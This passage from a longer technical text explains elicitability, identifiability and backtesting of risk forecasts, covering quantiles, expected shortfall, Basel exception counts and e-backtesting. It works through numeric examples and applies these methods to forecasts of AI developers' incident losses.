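Quantiles have a further problem when losses are concentrated at a few amounts. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a quantile is elicitable for all distributions but identifiable only for those in which the probability of a loss at or below the quantile is exactly α. In the quarterly example, the true 95% quantile is $1 million, but the probability of a loss at or below $1 million is 98%, so the expected V is 0.03. With enough data, the test would reject a truthful company for overstating its risk. Reporting 0 gives an expected V of −0.05,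 and no report makes it zero. AI incident losses will often follow this pattern, with nothing in most periods and a few large amounts in the rest. An evaluator could instead ask for the probability of a loss above a fixed amount, which is identifiable whatever the distribution.

### How the two notions are related

Scores are connected to identification functions because a smooth expected score has zero slope at its minimum. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), a machine-learning paper, notes that if a score is convex and differentiable in the report, its derivative is an identification function. The derivative of squared error is 2(x − y), which is twice the identification function for the mean. For the pinball loss, raising the report by one dollar changes the expected penalty by P(Y ≤ x) − α, which is the expected V for a quantile.

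The recipe also works in reverse. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, build scores by integrating an identification function:

S(x, y) = ∫ V(r, y) w(r) dr + κ(y)

The integral runs from a fixed starting point up to the report x, w is a positive weight, and κ is any term that doesn't depend on the report. For the mean, V(r, y) = r − y. A constant weight of 2 gives x² − 2xy, and adding y² gives squared error. A weight of 1/r² gives ln x + y/x, which is QLIKE. This weight is largest at low values of r, which is why QLIKE penalised the company that reported 0.50 much more than the one that reported 1.80.

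For a functional that is a single number, Steinwart and colleagues proved that being identifiable, being elicitable and having convex level sets are equivalent under some conditions. They consider distributions with bounded densities and require the functional to be continuous, so that a small change in the distribution changes the value only slightly. They also require that, for any distribution, some arbitrarily small change raises the value and another lowers it. The mode is not continuous, because when a distribution has two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny change can move the mode from one to the other. The 95% quantile of the quarterly loss fails the last requirement, because shifting a little probability leaves it at $1 million.

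Even without these conditions, an identifiable functional must have convex level sets. Fissler and Hoga (2021), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, give a short proof. Suppose the true value is t under both F and G. Then the expected V at t is zero under each of them. For a mixture with weight λ on G, it is

(1 − λ) E_F V(t, Y) + λ E_G V(t, Y) = 0

so t must be the true value for the mixture too. The variance therefore isn't identifiable on its own, for the same reason that it isn't elicitable.

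Reporting the mean a together with the variance v solves this problem, as it did for elicitability. The identification function has two components, a − y and v + a² − y². Both have an expected value of zero only when a is the true mean and v is the true variance. Fissler and Hoga prove more generally that if a functional becomes identifiable once the value of another identifiable functional is known, then the pair is identifiable.

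The corresponding statement for elicitability is false, so when a forecaster reports several numbers, the functionals they estimate can be identifiable without being elicitable. An evaluator can integrate a two-part identification function V into a single score only if its cross-derivatives match, meaning that the first component changes with the second report at the same rate as the second component changes with the first report. Multiplying V by a matrix that depends on the reports can make the cross-derivatives match, but for some pairs of functionals no matrix works, so those pairs are not elicitable. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows that convex level sets don't guarantee a score for vectors either.

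### Calibration on average and conditional calibration

Suppose the probability of an incident is 2% every week, and a developer reports 0% and 4% in alternate weeks. Every report is wrong, but the average report is 2%, incidents occur in about 2% of weeks, and the average of V is close to zero.

Nolde and Ziegel call reports calibrated on average if the expected V is zero in every period, and conditionally calibrated if it is zero in every period *given everything known beforehand*. The developer meets the weaker standard if a coin toss decides whether it starts with 0% or 4%, because each week's report is then equally likely to be 2 percentage points too low or too high. With a fixed order, the expected V alternates between −0.02 and 0.02, and only its average over time is zero. The developer passes a test of the overall average in both cases, but it fails the stricter standard because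 anyone who has read a week's report knows whether it is too low or too high.

To test conditional calibration, the evaluator multiplies each V by a test function h, which is a number computed from information available before the outcome. If the reports are conditionally calibrated, the expected value of hV is zero for every possible h. Nolde and Ziegel use a Wald-type test, which divides the square of an average by an estimate of its variance. With one test function and n periods, the statistic is

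T = (Σ hₜVₜ)² / Σ (hₜVₜ)²

If the reports are conditionally calibrated and n is large, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore rejects the reports at the 5% level when T is above 3.84.

Suppose the developer's record covers 500 weeks with 10 incidents, 5 in weeks when it reported 0% and 5 in weeks when it reported 4%. With h = 1 in every week, the sum of V is 500 × 0.02 − 10 = 0, so T is 0 and the developer passes easily. Now let h be 1 in the weeks with a report of 4% and −1 in the weeks with a report of 0%, which gives the following numbers.

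| Weeks | Sum of hV | Sum of (hV)² |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 4% | 250 × 0.04 − 5 = 5 | 245 × 0.04² + 5 × 0.96² = 5 |
| Report of 0% | 5 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

T is 10² / 10 = 10, and the test rejects the reports, but it needs a long record to do so. After 100 weeks with one incident in each half, T would be only 2. A person reading the record would catch this developer sooner, because a single incident in a week with a reported probability of 0% proves that report wrong.

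With several test functions, the evaluator stacks the products hV into a vector z and computes

T = n z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ z̄

where z̄ is the average of the vectors and Ω̂ is the average of zz′. The threshold depends on the number of test functions and is 5.99 for two. Using the constant 1 and the report itself as test functions again gives T = 10 in the example, so the evaluator could have caught the developer without suspecting any pattern in advance. For quantiles, Nolde and Ziegel suggest adding the values of V from previous periods. These detect clusters, in which one exceedance makes another more likely the next day.

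No finite list of test functions covers everything that was known beforehand. Suppose the example is reversed, so that the true probability alternates between 0% and 4% while the developer reports 2% every week. Because the report never changes, using it as a test function can't reveal the error. An evaluator would have to know which weeks carry the 4% risk, perhaps because the developer ships updates every second Monday, and use a test function that separates those weeks from the others.

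### Counting exceedances at banks

The most established calibration test comes from bank supervision. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervisors, described the method in its now-superseded *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). Under the current rules, in the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own risk model states a 99% quantile for each day's trading loss. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the quantile or if either figure is missing, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

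If the quantiles are right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception whatever happened before, and the number of exceptions in 250 trading days follows a binomial distribution:

P(k exceptions) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The expected number of exceptions is 2.5. Nolde and Ziegel call it remarkable that this result for one-day forecasts requires essentially no assumptions about the losses. Markets may be calm one month and volatile the next, as long as the bank adjusts its quantile to match.

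The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the counts into three zones. The amber zone, called yellow in earlier versions, starts at the count where the cumulative probability for an accurate model reaches 95%, and the red zone starts where it reaches 99.99%. The last four columns of the table give the chance of landing in each zone, depending on the percentage of days on which the loss really stays within the bank's figure.

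| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | 99% (accurate) | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The multiplier raises the capital the bank must hold. In the red zone the supervisor may also forbid the model. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off works well. With a cut-off at five exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject about one in nine accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models whose losses exceed the stated quantile twice as often as they should.

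Banks at least get 250 outcomes a year. A developer that forecasts quarterly losses would need more than 62 years to collect as many.

Passing the test does not show that the estimates are right. Nolde and Ziegel explain that showing this would require controlling the test's power, its chance of catching a wrong model, which is practically impossible because a model can be wrong in too many ways. A bank could also pass without knowing anything about the risk. It could report a quantile of $1 trillion on 247 days and, on the other three, a figure so low that the loss is certain to exceed it. It would then have exactly three exceptions and stay in the green zone. Comparing the exceptions with the reported figures would expose this, but the Basel test only counts the exceptions.

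An honest but poorly informed forecaster is harder to detect. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated an asset whose average return changed from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's average, and the other knew only the overall distribution of returns. The calibration tests readily accepted the second forecaster's quantiles, because losses exceeded them about as often as predicted. The researchers argue that every test of this type has the same weakness, since it judges a forecast only against the information used to make it. Detecting the second forecaster requires a comparison with a better-informed one.

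The Basel test is also one-sided. A bank that reports $1 trillion every day never has an exception and always passes. Nolde and Ziegel note that supervisors don't mind this, because overstating the risk only makes a bank hold more capital than it needs. This reasoning is less convincing for AI developers, because if a developer publishes the same enormous figure for each of its models, nobody can use the figures to decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

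Nolde and Ziegel suggest that a prudent regulator could reverse the burden of proof, presuming that a bank's figures are no higher than the true quantiles until the bank's record showed otherwise. With 250 days of data, however, no bank could overturn that presumption at the 5% level, because even a bank whose quantiles are exactly right has an 8.1% chance of no exceptions. A bank would need at least 299 days without an exception. A bank with exactly right quantiles would manage that only about 5% of the time, so the reversed test would give banks a reason to overstate their risk.

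### Losses when another party is in distress

Some risk measures describe how one party's losses behave when another party is in trouble. CoVaR is a quantile of one party's loss, given that a second party's loss is in a stated worst share of its cases, such as the worst 5%. CoES is the expected shortfall under the same condition, and marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the mean loss. Economists developed these measures to study how banks endanger each other. They would also suit a developer that depends on one cloud provider, or an insurer that covers many companies using the same model.

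Fissler and Hoga proved that CoVaR, CoES and MES are neither identifiable nor elicitable on their own. An example with MES shows why. Distress here means the worst half of a cloud provider's outcomes, which keeps the arithmetic short. All losses are in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | Provider's loss (equally likely values) | Developer's loss in each case | Developer's average loss in distress |
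|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1, 2 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| G | 3, 4 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| Even mixture of F and G | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5 |

In the mixture, the provider's worst half consists of losses of 3 and 4, and in those two cases the developer loses 0 once and 10 once. The MES of the mixture is therefore 5, although it is 10 in both scenarios, so its level sets are not convex. Fissler and Hoga conclude that regulation based only on these measures is pointless, because nobody could check the forecasts or compare them sensibly.

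Their remedy starts with asking for one more number, the threshold at which the provider's distress begins. Let z be the provider's loss, y the developer's loss, v the reported threshold, m the reported MES and β the threshold's quantile level. The identification function has two components:

V₁ = 1 − β if z ≤ v, and −β if z > v

V₂ = m − y if z > v, and 0 otherwise

V₁ tests the threshold, and V₂ tests the average loss on the days beyond it. The mixture no longer causes a contradiction, because the true reports are now (1, 10) for F, (3, 10) for G and (2, 5) for the mixture.

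Both components are necessary. Fissler and Hoga criticise an earlier test of CoVaR by Banulescu-Radu and colleagues for checking only how often both parties' losses exceeded their reported levels. At the 95% level for both, this should happen with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If a forecaster instead reports the provider's 97.5% quantile, and the developer's 90% quantile given a provider loss beyond that level, the probability is 0.025 × 0.10, which is also 0.25%, so the two errors cancel and the test can't detect them.

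When the threshold is included, all three measures can be tested for calibration, but no ordinary score can rank forecasters. Fissler and Hoga proved that three combinations are identifiable but not elicitable, at least by scores whose expected value is smooth: the threshold with CoVaR, the threshold with MES, and the threshold with both CoVaR and CoES. This is because the cross-derivatives of the expected score can't be made to match. Fissler and Hoga knew of only one other such case in the literature.

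For rankings they propose a score with two parts. The forecaster with the better threshold score wins, and the conditional loss score only breaks ties. Applied literally to data, this rule would nearly always ignore the conditional loss, since two average scores are almost never equal. Their test therefore checks whether the two sets of thresholds are about equally accurate and, if they are, which forecaster predicts the conditional losses better. If one set of thresholds is clearly better, both forecasters should use it and repeat the comparison.

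Fissler and Hoga tried this on 4,193 daily forecasts of losses on the German DAX index, given distress in the American S&P 500 at the 95% level. About 210 of these days should count as distress, and the two models they compared gave 213 and 218. The DAX loss exceeded the forecast CoVaR on 15 and 16 of them, where about 11 would be expected. The more elaborate model scored better, with p-values of about 3%, on more than sixteen years of daily data. The Basel rules use 250 days, in which an evaluator would see about 12 days of distress and, most likely, at most one on which the loss exceeded the CoVaR.

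## Expected shortfall and joint reports

A quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it, so it can fall even when a company's worst losses grow. The company in the quarterly example loses $0, $1 million or $50 million, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose it adopts a safeguard that prevents all the $1 million losses but doubles the $50 million loss to $100 million. Its 95% quantile falls from $1 million to $0, but its expected shortfall at 95%, the average loss in the worst 5% of quarters, rises from $20.6 million to $40 million.

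Quantiles can also mislead someone who combines risks. Suppose an insurer covers two developers, each with an independent 4% chance of losing $10 million. The 95% quantile is 0 for each developer but $10 million for the two together, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%. The expected shortfall at the same level is $8 million for each and $10.3 million for both, less than the $16 million sum, which reflects the benefit of spreading risk. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) notes that the expected shortfall of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate expected shortfalls, while value at risk, the quantile measure, sometimes does exceed the corresponding sum.

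Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, reply that combining two firms may create risk, citing the 2008 merger of Bank of America and Merrill Lynch. They also point out that expected shortfall can fail to reflect a catastrophic loss, because the average over the tail stays the same if a loss grows while its probability shrinks in proportion. In the quarterly example, replacing the 2% chance of losing $50 million with a 0.2% chance of losing $491 million leaves the expected shortfall at $20.6 million.

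### Why no score works for expected shortfall alone

Expected shortfall is not elicitable, because two distributions can have the same expected shortfall while a mixture of them has a different one. The table gives an example at the 90% level, where expected shortfall is the average of the worst 10% of cases.

| Distribution of the loss | 90% quantile | Expected shortfall at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 10 | 10 | 10 |
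| 5% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 0 | (0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.10 = 10 |
| Even mixture of the two | 10 | (0.025 × 20 + 0.075 × 10) / 0.10 = 12.5 |

If expected shortfall were elicitable or identifiable, its value for the mixture would also be 10. An evaluator therefore cannot score or test expected shortfall on its own.

The value rises because the mixture has a different set of worst cases. Under the second distribution, half of the worst 10% are cases with no loss, but in the mixture, losses of 10 are common enough to replace them. Which losses count towards the average depends on where the tail begins, which the quantile shows and the expected shortfall does not. In the table, the quantile differs between the first two distributions.

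### A score for the pair

Fissler and Ziegel proved, in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, that the quantile and the expected shortfall at the same level are elicitable together. A fact that Oestmann and Dickhaus take from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) helps to explain why. Let v be the reported quantile, y the loss and α the level, and write (y − v)⁺ for the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. Define

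L(v, y) = v + (y − v)⁺ / (1 − α)

Raising v by one dollar adds a dollar to L but subtracts 1/(1 − α) dollars whenever the loss exceeds v. The expected value of L therefore falls as v rises, until the probability of a loss above v has dropped to 1 − α. This happens at the α-quantile, where the expected value of L equals the expected shortfall. In the quarterly example, the expected value of L is 21.6 for v = 0, 20.6 for v = 1 and 50 for v = 50.

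L is the pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus the loss itself. The expected shortfall is therefore the mean loss plus the lowest possible expected pinball loss divided by 1 − α, which is 1.08 + 0.976/0.05 = 20.6. Similarly, the variance is the lowest possible expected squared error, which is reached by forecasting the mean. The variance becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the mean, just as the expected shortfall does when the forecaster also reports the α-quantile.

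The score for the pair can then treat L as if it were the outcome. Nolde and Ziegel give this version, in which r is the reported expected shortfall and must be positive:

S(v, r, y) = (y − v)⁺ / r + (1 − α)(v/r − 1 + ln r)

Rearranging it gives

S(v, r, y) = (1 − α)(L(v, y)/r + ln r − 1)

Apart from constants, this is QLIKE with L in place of the outcome. It works because, for any positive r, the expected penalty is lowest when the expected L is lowest, which happens when v is the true quantile. The expected L is then the true expected shortfall, m, and m/r + ln r is lowest at r = m.

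The table applies the score to the quarterly example at the 95% level. All three companies report the correct quantile.

| Report (v, r) | Penalty without a disaster | Penalty in a disaster | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20.6), the truth | 0.104 | 2.482 | 0.151 |
| (1, 5) | 0.040 | 9.840 | 0.236 |
| (1, 40) | 0.136 | 1.361 | 0.160 |

The score penalizes understatement more than overstatement. Reporting 5 instead of 20.6 understates the risk by a factor of 4.12 and raises the expected penalty by 0.085, while overstating it by the same factor raises the penalty by only 0.033. A regulator would probably welcome this asymmetry, but it shows up in the scores only after a disaster. In every quarter without one, the company that reports 5 has the best score of the three. A single disaster cancels the lead it gains over the truthful company in about 116 quarters without one.

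The many other joint scores each combine a Bregman score, such as QLIKE, applied to r and L, with an optional quantile score for v. The two parts must meet conditions that keep them from conflicting. Squared error, (r − L)², shows why these conditions matter. If it were the penalty, a company could report (50, 50). Because no loss exceeds 50, L would always be 50 and the penalty always zero, although both figures are wrong.

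In 2014, Acerbi and Székely proposed a joint score related to squared error, on the assumption that expected shortfall is never more than W times the quantile. Nolde and Ziegel object that nobody can say in general how large W should be. At the 97.5% level, expected shortfall is about 1.2 times the quantile for normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, but 40.2 times the quantile in the quarterly example, so a value of W chosen for bank portfolios could easily be too low for AI incidents.

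### Other averages and summaries of the tail

Expected shortfall is the mean of the tail, but there are other ways to summarise the tail. Fissler and colleagues (2024) apply any functional, which they call the generator, to the distribution of the worst cases. Using the mean as the generator gives expected shortfall, while using an expectile gives the tail expectile, which puts more weight on the largest losses within the tail.

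If the generator is identifiable, the tail measure and the quantile are provably identifiable together. They are also jointly elicitable if the generator is elicitable and its score satisfies a monotonicity condition. The tail expectile meets these conditions, so a regulator who finds expected shortfall too lenient towards extreme losses has an alternative that can be checked against outcomes.

The requirement on the generator is also necessary. The standard deviation is not elicitable, so if a developer published only a quantile and the standard deviation of its losses beyond that quantile, an evaluator would have no score that rewards reporting the true pair. The developer would also have to publish the mean of those losses.

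### The dispute over backtesting

Gneiting's remark that expected shortfall is not elicitable started an argument about whether anyone could check banks' estimates of it. He suggested that the finding might count against the measure and might partly explain why researchers had published so little on evaluating forecasts of it.

Kou and Peng drew a stronger conclusion, doubting that anyone could construct a direct test of expected shortfall, meaning one that checks only the reported figure. They found none in the literature. Quantiles have direct tests, such as the Basel count of exceptions, because the chance of exceeding a correct quantile is known, whereas the chance of exceeding a correct expected shortfall depends on the shape of the whole tail. Kou and Peng accepted that indirect tests existed, which check the figure together with other parts of the bank's model. But if a bank failed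 one, the regulator wouldn't know whether the expected shortfall or something else was wrong.

They proposed median shortfall instead, the median loss in the worst cases. At the 95% level this is simply the 97.5% quantile, so every method for quantiles applies. They also proved that the mean and the quantiles are the only elicitable measures that satisfy a set of economic axioms. (Expectiles are elicitable too, but must break one of the axioms.)

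When disasters are rare, median shortfall can fail to reflect their size. In the quarterly example it is $1 million, the same as the 95% quantile, and it would still be $1 million if the disaster cost $500 million. Kou and Peng count its stability as an advantage. For a $1 million portfolio of S&P 500 shares, they compared a model with normally distributed shocks and one with heavier tails. At the 97.5% level, switching to the heavier-tailed model raised the expected shortfall by $2,104, from $20,586 to $22,690, and the median shortfall by $1,111. This stability is useful when a figure has legal force, because two reasonable models then give similar results. But the two models differ in the tail, and someone worried about catastrophes would want a measure that reflects that difference.

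Acerbi and Székely answered the doubts about testing in the magazine *Risk* in December 2014, arguing that elicitability is irrelevant to validation, as Fissler and colleagues recount in their 2015 note on backtesting. To test whether a model is correct, an evaluator needs only a statistic whose distribution is known, at least approximately, if the model is right. Acerbi and Székely supplied three such tests. All three are indirect in Kou and Peng's sense. The evaluator has to simulate losses from the bank's forecast distribution, so the bank must disclose much more than two numbers.

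A test of the two reported numbers exists as well. In the notation above, its identification function has the components

V₁ = 1 − α if y ≤ v, and −α if y > v

V₂ = r − L(v, y)

V₁ is the usual test of the quantile. V₂ has a negative expected value whenever r is below the true expected shortfall, whatever quantile the company reports, because a wrong quantile can only raise the expected L. In the quarterly example, a company that reports 5 has an expected V₂ of −15.6 or lower. Nolde and Ziegel derive an equivalent inequality. On average, therefore, a company can't hide an understated expected shortfall by misreporting its quantile.

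Kou and Peng's objection still applies in the other direction. A company that reports the correct expected shortfall of 20.6 with a quantile of 0 has an expected V₂ of −1, so in a long enough record it would seem to have understated its tail. The test detects a wrong pair but doesn't always show which number is wrong.

The exact formula matters when losses take only a few possible values. An older test, from McNeil and Frey (2000), averages the gap between the loss and the reported expected shortfall, adjusted for volatility, over the periods when the loss exceeds the quantile. In the quarterly example those losses are always 50, which is 29.4 above the true expected shortfall, so a truthful company would fail. V₂ avoids this because L, which is 1 in a quarter without a disaster and 981 in a quarter with one, has an expected value of 20.6, equal to the true expected shortfall.

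Fissler and colleagues accepted in 2015 that validation doesn't require elicitability, but argued that validation is the wrong goal for a regulator. If a bank's model fails, the regulator falls back on a standard model, which might have failed the same test and might be worse. To compare the two models fairly, the regulator needs a consistent score. The joint score is consistent, so the regulator can use it to rank the bank's pairs of figures against the standard model's.

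In a later version of their paper, Kou and Peng gave a counterexample to this use of joint scores. A bank's true quantile at the 97.5% level is 0.460 and its true expected shortfall is 0.838. The bank reports the correct quantile but understates the expected shortfall, while the benchmark model gives the correct expected shortfall but understates the quantile by the same percentage. Under the joint score Fissler and colleagues used, the bank scores better than the benchmark for any understatement up to 45%, although only the benchmark reports the correct expected shortfall.

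The result depends heavily on the score. With the logarithmic score above and an understatement of 45%, the expected penalty exceeds that of the true values by 0.0017 for the benchmark and 0.0055 for the bank, so the benchmark scores better. Kou and Peng also showed that, for a bank with losses 15 times as large, the score they criticised hardly changes with the reported expected shortfall, which would let large banks understate it more freely. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the losses and reports by 15 adds the same constant to every company's penalty and leaves the differences unchanged.

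Part of the objection applies to every joint score, because a joint score ranks pairs of quantile and expected shortfall. In the quarterly example, a company that reports (10, 20.6) has the expected shortfall exactly right, yet it scores worse than one that reports (1, 13). An evaluator who cares only about the tail average can reduce the problem by making both forecasters use the same quantile, so that the ranking depends only on their figures for expected shortfall. If the shared quantile is slightly wrong, the expected shortfall that scores best is slightly too high. With a shared quantile of 0, for instance, it is 21.6 instead of 20.6.

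### What the Basel rules adopted

In a 2013 consultation, the Basel Committee proposed replacing the 99% quantile with expected shortfall at 97.5% in the capital rules for banks' trading books, because a quantile leaves out the size of the losses beyond it. Oestmann and Dickhaus confirm that the newer guidelines use expected shortfall. According to Nolde and Ziegel, expected shortfall at 97.5% is about as large as the 99% quantile when losses are normally distributed. In that case, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and the quantile is 2.33.

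The capital a bank must hold depends on expected shortfall, but the best-known test, the daily count of exceptions, still uses the 99% quantile. A bank that estimated this quantile accurately would pass the test even if its model badly understated the losses beyond it. AI regulators could repeat this mistake by asking developers for a tail average and then checking only how often losses exceed a threshold.

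### Betting against the reported figures

Many tests of expected shortfall require the evaluator to fix the number of outcomes in advance. An evaluator who instead checks the results every month and stops at the first bad one will reject too many truthful companies. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2026) introduced e-backtesting, which removes this restriction. Oestmann and Dickhaus describe the method and study how much data it needs.

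The method imagines a gambler who bets that a company has understated its risk. For each period the gambler computes

e = (y − v)⁺ / ((1 − α)(r − v))

where r must be larger than v. This is the amount that a one-dollar bet pays back. If the quantile is right and the reported expected shortfall is at least as large as the true one, the bet pays back at most one dollar on average, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the company has understated its expected shortfall, the bet pays back more than one dollar on average, even if the quantile is wrong. In the quarterly example, a bet against the true report (1, 20.6) pays back 50 in a disaster and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.02 × 50 = 1. A bet against (1, 5) pays back 245 in a disaster, for an average of 4.9.

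The gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a share λ of the current wealth M in each period:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 − λₜ + λₜeₜ)

The gambler may change the share each period, as long as the choice comes before the outcome is known. If the company's figures are right, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the gambler's wealth *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every period and reject the figures as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting figures that are right. This guarantee holds even if the evaluator stops early or continues for longer than planned.

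Suppose the gambler stakes 1.6% of their wealth, which is close to the best share, against the company that reports (1, 5). Each quarter without a disaster multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.984, and each disaster multiplies it by about 4.9. Two disasters bring the wealth to 20 if at most 11 disaster-free quarters come before the second. At the average growth rate, however, reaching 20 takes about 187 quarters, or 47 years, even though the company has understated its expected shortfall by a factor of four.

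A real gambler has to learn the best share to bet. Oestmann and Dickhaus compare rules that choose the share that would have earned the most in the past. One rule pairs the company's past reports with their outcomes. Another applies the company's current report to all its past losses, which works better when the reports vary a lot. They recommend a mixture of the two, or a version that uses only the last 50 periods if errors are likely to come in clusters. In a simulation where volatility rose and fell but the reports stayed constant, the ordinary mixture reached a wealth of 20 within 1,000 outcomes in 2.8% of runs, and the 50-period version did so in 18.8%.

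They also estimated how many outcomes the mixture needs for an 80% chance of reaching 20. In the table, "gap" is the difference between the expected shortfall and the quantile. The heavy-tailed losses follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| What the company understates | Normal losses, 95% level | Normal losses, 99% level | Heavy-tailed losses, 95% level | Heavy-tailed losses, 99% level |
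|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures, by half | 59 | 84 | 90 | 176 |
| Both figures, by 10% | 1,610 | 2,861 | 4,118 | over 6,000 |
| Only the gap, by half | 1,223 | over 6,000 | 1,525 | over 6,000 |

For normal losses at the 95% level, halving the gap lowers the expected shortfall by only about 10%, so the last row resembles the second more than the first. The amount of data needed depends mostly on how far the reported expected shortfall lies below the true one.

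The level matters because the bet pays only on losses beyond the quantile, and higher levels have fewer of them. Oestmann and Dickhaus derive approximate bounds on the number of outcomes needed in the most favourable case, where all losses beyond the quantile are the same size. To detect a halved gap with the same power and threshold, the bounds are 601 outcomes at the 95% level, 3,123 at 99% and 31,246 at 99.9%. No number of outcomes guarantees detection for every loss distribution, because the tail average may come almost entirely from a loss too rare to appear in the record.

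A lower threshold saves time but loses the guarantee on the error rate. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend 3.5 for an error rate of about 5%, because they found 20 very cautious. When the reported figures were right and losses were normal, the wealth reached 20 in only 0.16% of runs of up to 1,000 outcomes, and reached 3.5 in 3.7%. The lower threshold would cut the 1,223 outcomes in the table to 722. But the 5% error rate would then be based only on simulations with smooth tails, and AI incident losses may not resemble them.

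### What a developer has to publish

For others to be able to check its tail average, a developer has to publish both that average and the quantile at the same level before the period begins. It also has to give the formula, because definitions of a tail average can produce different values when individual loss amounts have nonzero probability. The methods above assume the definition that gives $20.6 million in the quarterly example. A complete statement for one quarter might read: "For losses from incidents involving this model between 1 January and 31 March 2027, our best estimate of the 95% quantile is $1 million. Our best estimate of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, including only enough of the probability at $1 million to bring the total to 5%, is $20.6 million."

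The words "best estimate" matter because a developer that deliberately reports a cautious $40 million has a worse expected score than one that reports truthfully, but is no more likely to lose to the gambler. If the published figure is an upper bound, the evaluator should use only the bet.

After the period, the developer has to publish the loss in dollars, even if it was zero. A count of serious incidents would be enough to test the quantile but would not measure how large the losses in the tail are. The developer also has to repeat the exercise many times, and it can revise both figures each period, for example after updating its model.

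The choice of period and level largely determines whether the record will ever be long enough to score. A loss should exceed the quantile about once in 25 years with quarterly figures at the 99% level, and about five times a year with weekly figures at the 90% level. The weekly figures describe smaller, more ordinary losses than the ones that worry regulators most, so a developer might publish both. Readers could then use its record on the weekly figures to judge how far to trust the quarterly ones.

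## Rare events and heavy-tailed losses

An estimate can have a valid score even if too few outcomes will ever occur to use it. The probability of a disaster is elicitable and identifiable whatever the distribution, but a forecaster can be wrong about it by a factor of ten for a whole career without the error showing in the scores. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) adds that some scores vary so much from one outcome to the next that no realistic sample can distinguish between competing forecasts.

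### How many outcomes a small probability needs

Suppose a serious incident has a true probability of 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% and a rival says 0.1%. Under the log score, the rival's expected penalty is higher each year by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

The scores use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat. The gap between the two log scores, summed over the years, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the record is under one forecast than under the other. A ratio of 20 is fairly strong evidence, and ln 20 is about 3.0. At 0.014 nats a year, the better forecaster's lead takes about 213 years to reach that level.

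Each incident multiplies the ratio by 10 in favour of the 1% forecast, and each quiet year divides it by 1.009. One incident is therefore never enough, and two are enough only if both happen within the first 179 years. If no incident happens, the ratio increasingly favours the wrong forecast, reaching a factor of 20 after about 331 years.

Estimates of how often a language model does something per conversation can be tested much sooner than estimates of yearly rates, because conversations accumulate faster than years. If the true rate of some behaviour is 1 in 10,000 conversations and a rival estimate is 1 in 100,000, the expected gap in log score is 0.00014 nats per conversation, and reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes about 21,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day has that many in half an hour. This assumes that somebody recognises the behaviour every time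 and that the conversations are independent. They are not independent if, for example, a hundred users paste in the same malicious prompt, and the evaluator then learns little more from all of them than from one.

In the yearly example, the Brier score takes longer than the log score to identify the better forecaster. The Brier score has no likelihood ratio, so the last row of the table compares both scores by the number of years until the better forecaster's expected lead is 1.645 standard errors, the usual one-sided threshold at the 5% level.

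| 1% (true) against 0.1% | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap per year | 0.014 | 0.000081 |
| Quiet years that cancel the gain from one incident | 254 | 181 |
| Years until the lead is 1.645 standard errors | about 720 | about 1,320 |

Often there are no incidents to score, but an evaluator can still use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the probability. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the evaluator can exclude probabilities above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because an event with a higher probability would have had less than a 5% chance of never occurring in those trials. Supporting a claim of "at most 1% a year" takes 299 years without an incident. Supporting a claim of at most 3 in 100,000 conversations, the threshold in OpenAI's prediction about novel misaligned behaviour, takes about 100,000 conversations without one. In the running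 example, where a company has a 2% chance of losing $50 million each quarter, five years without such a loss exclude only probabilities above 14% a quarter.

### Expected losses that depend on one rare event

The 2% chance of a disaster accounts for $1.00 million of the company's expected loss of $1.08 million a quarter. Suppose a second company with the same risks leaves out disasters and reports $0.08 million. Under squared error, the second company scores better by about 1.0 on average in each quarter without a disaster. In a quarter with a disaster, the first company, which reports the full $1.08 million, scores better by 98.8, enough to offset about 99 quarters without one. But there is a 67% chance that 20 quarters pass without a disaster, and the second company then almost certainly has the better record. Switching to QLIKE, which penalises understatement heavily, barely helps, because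 the second company still scores better in about 65% of 20-quarter records.

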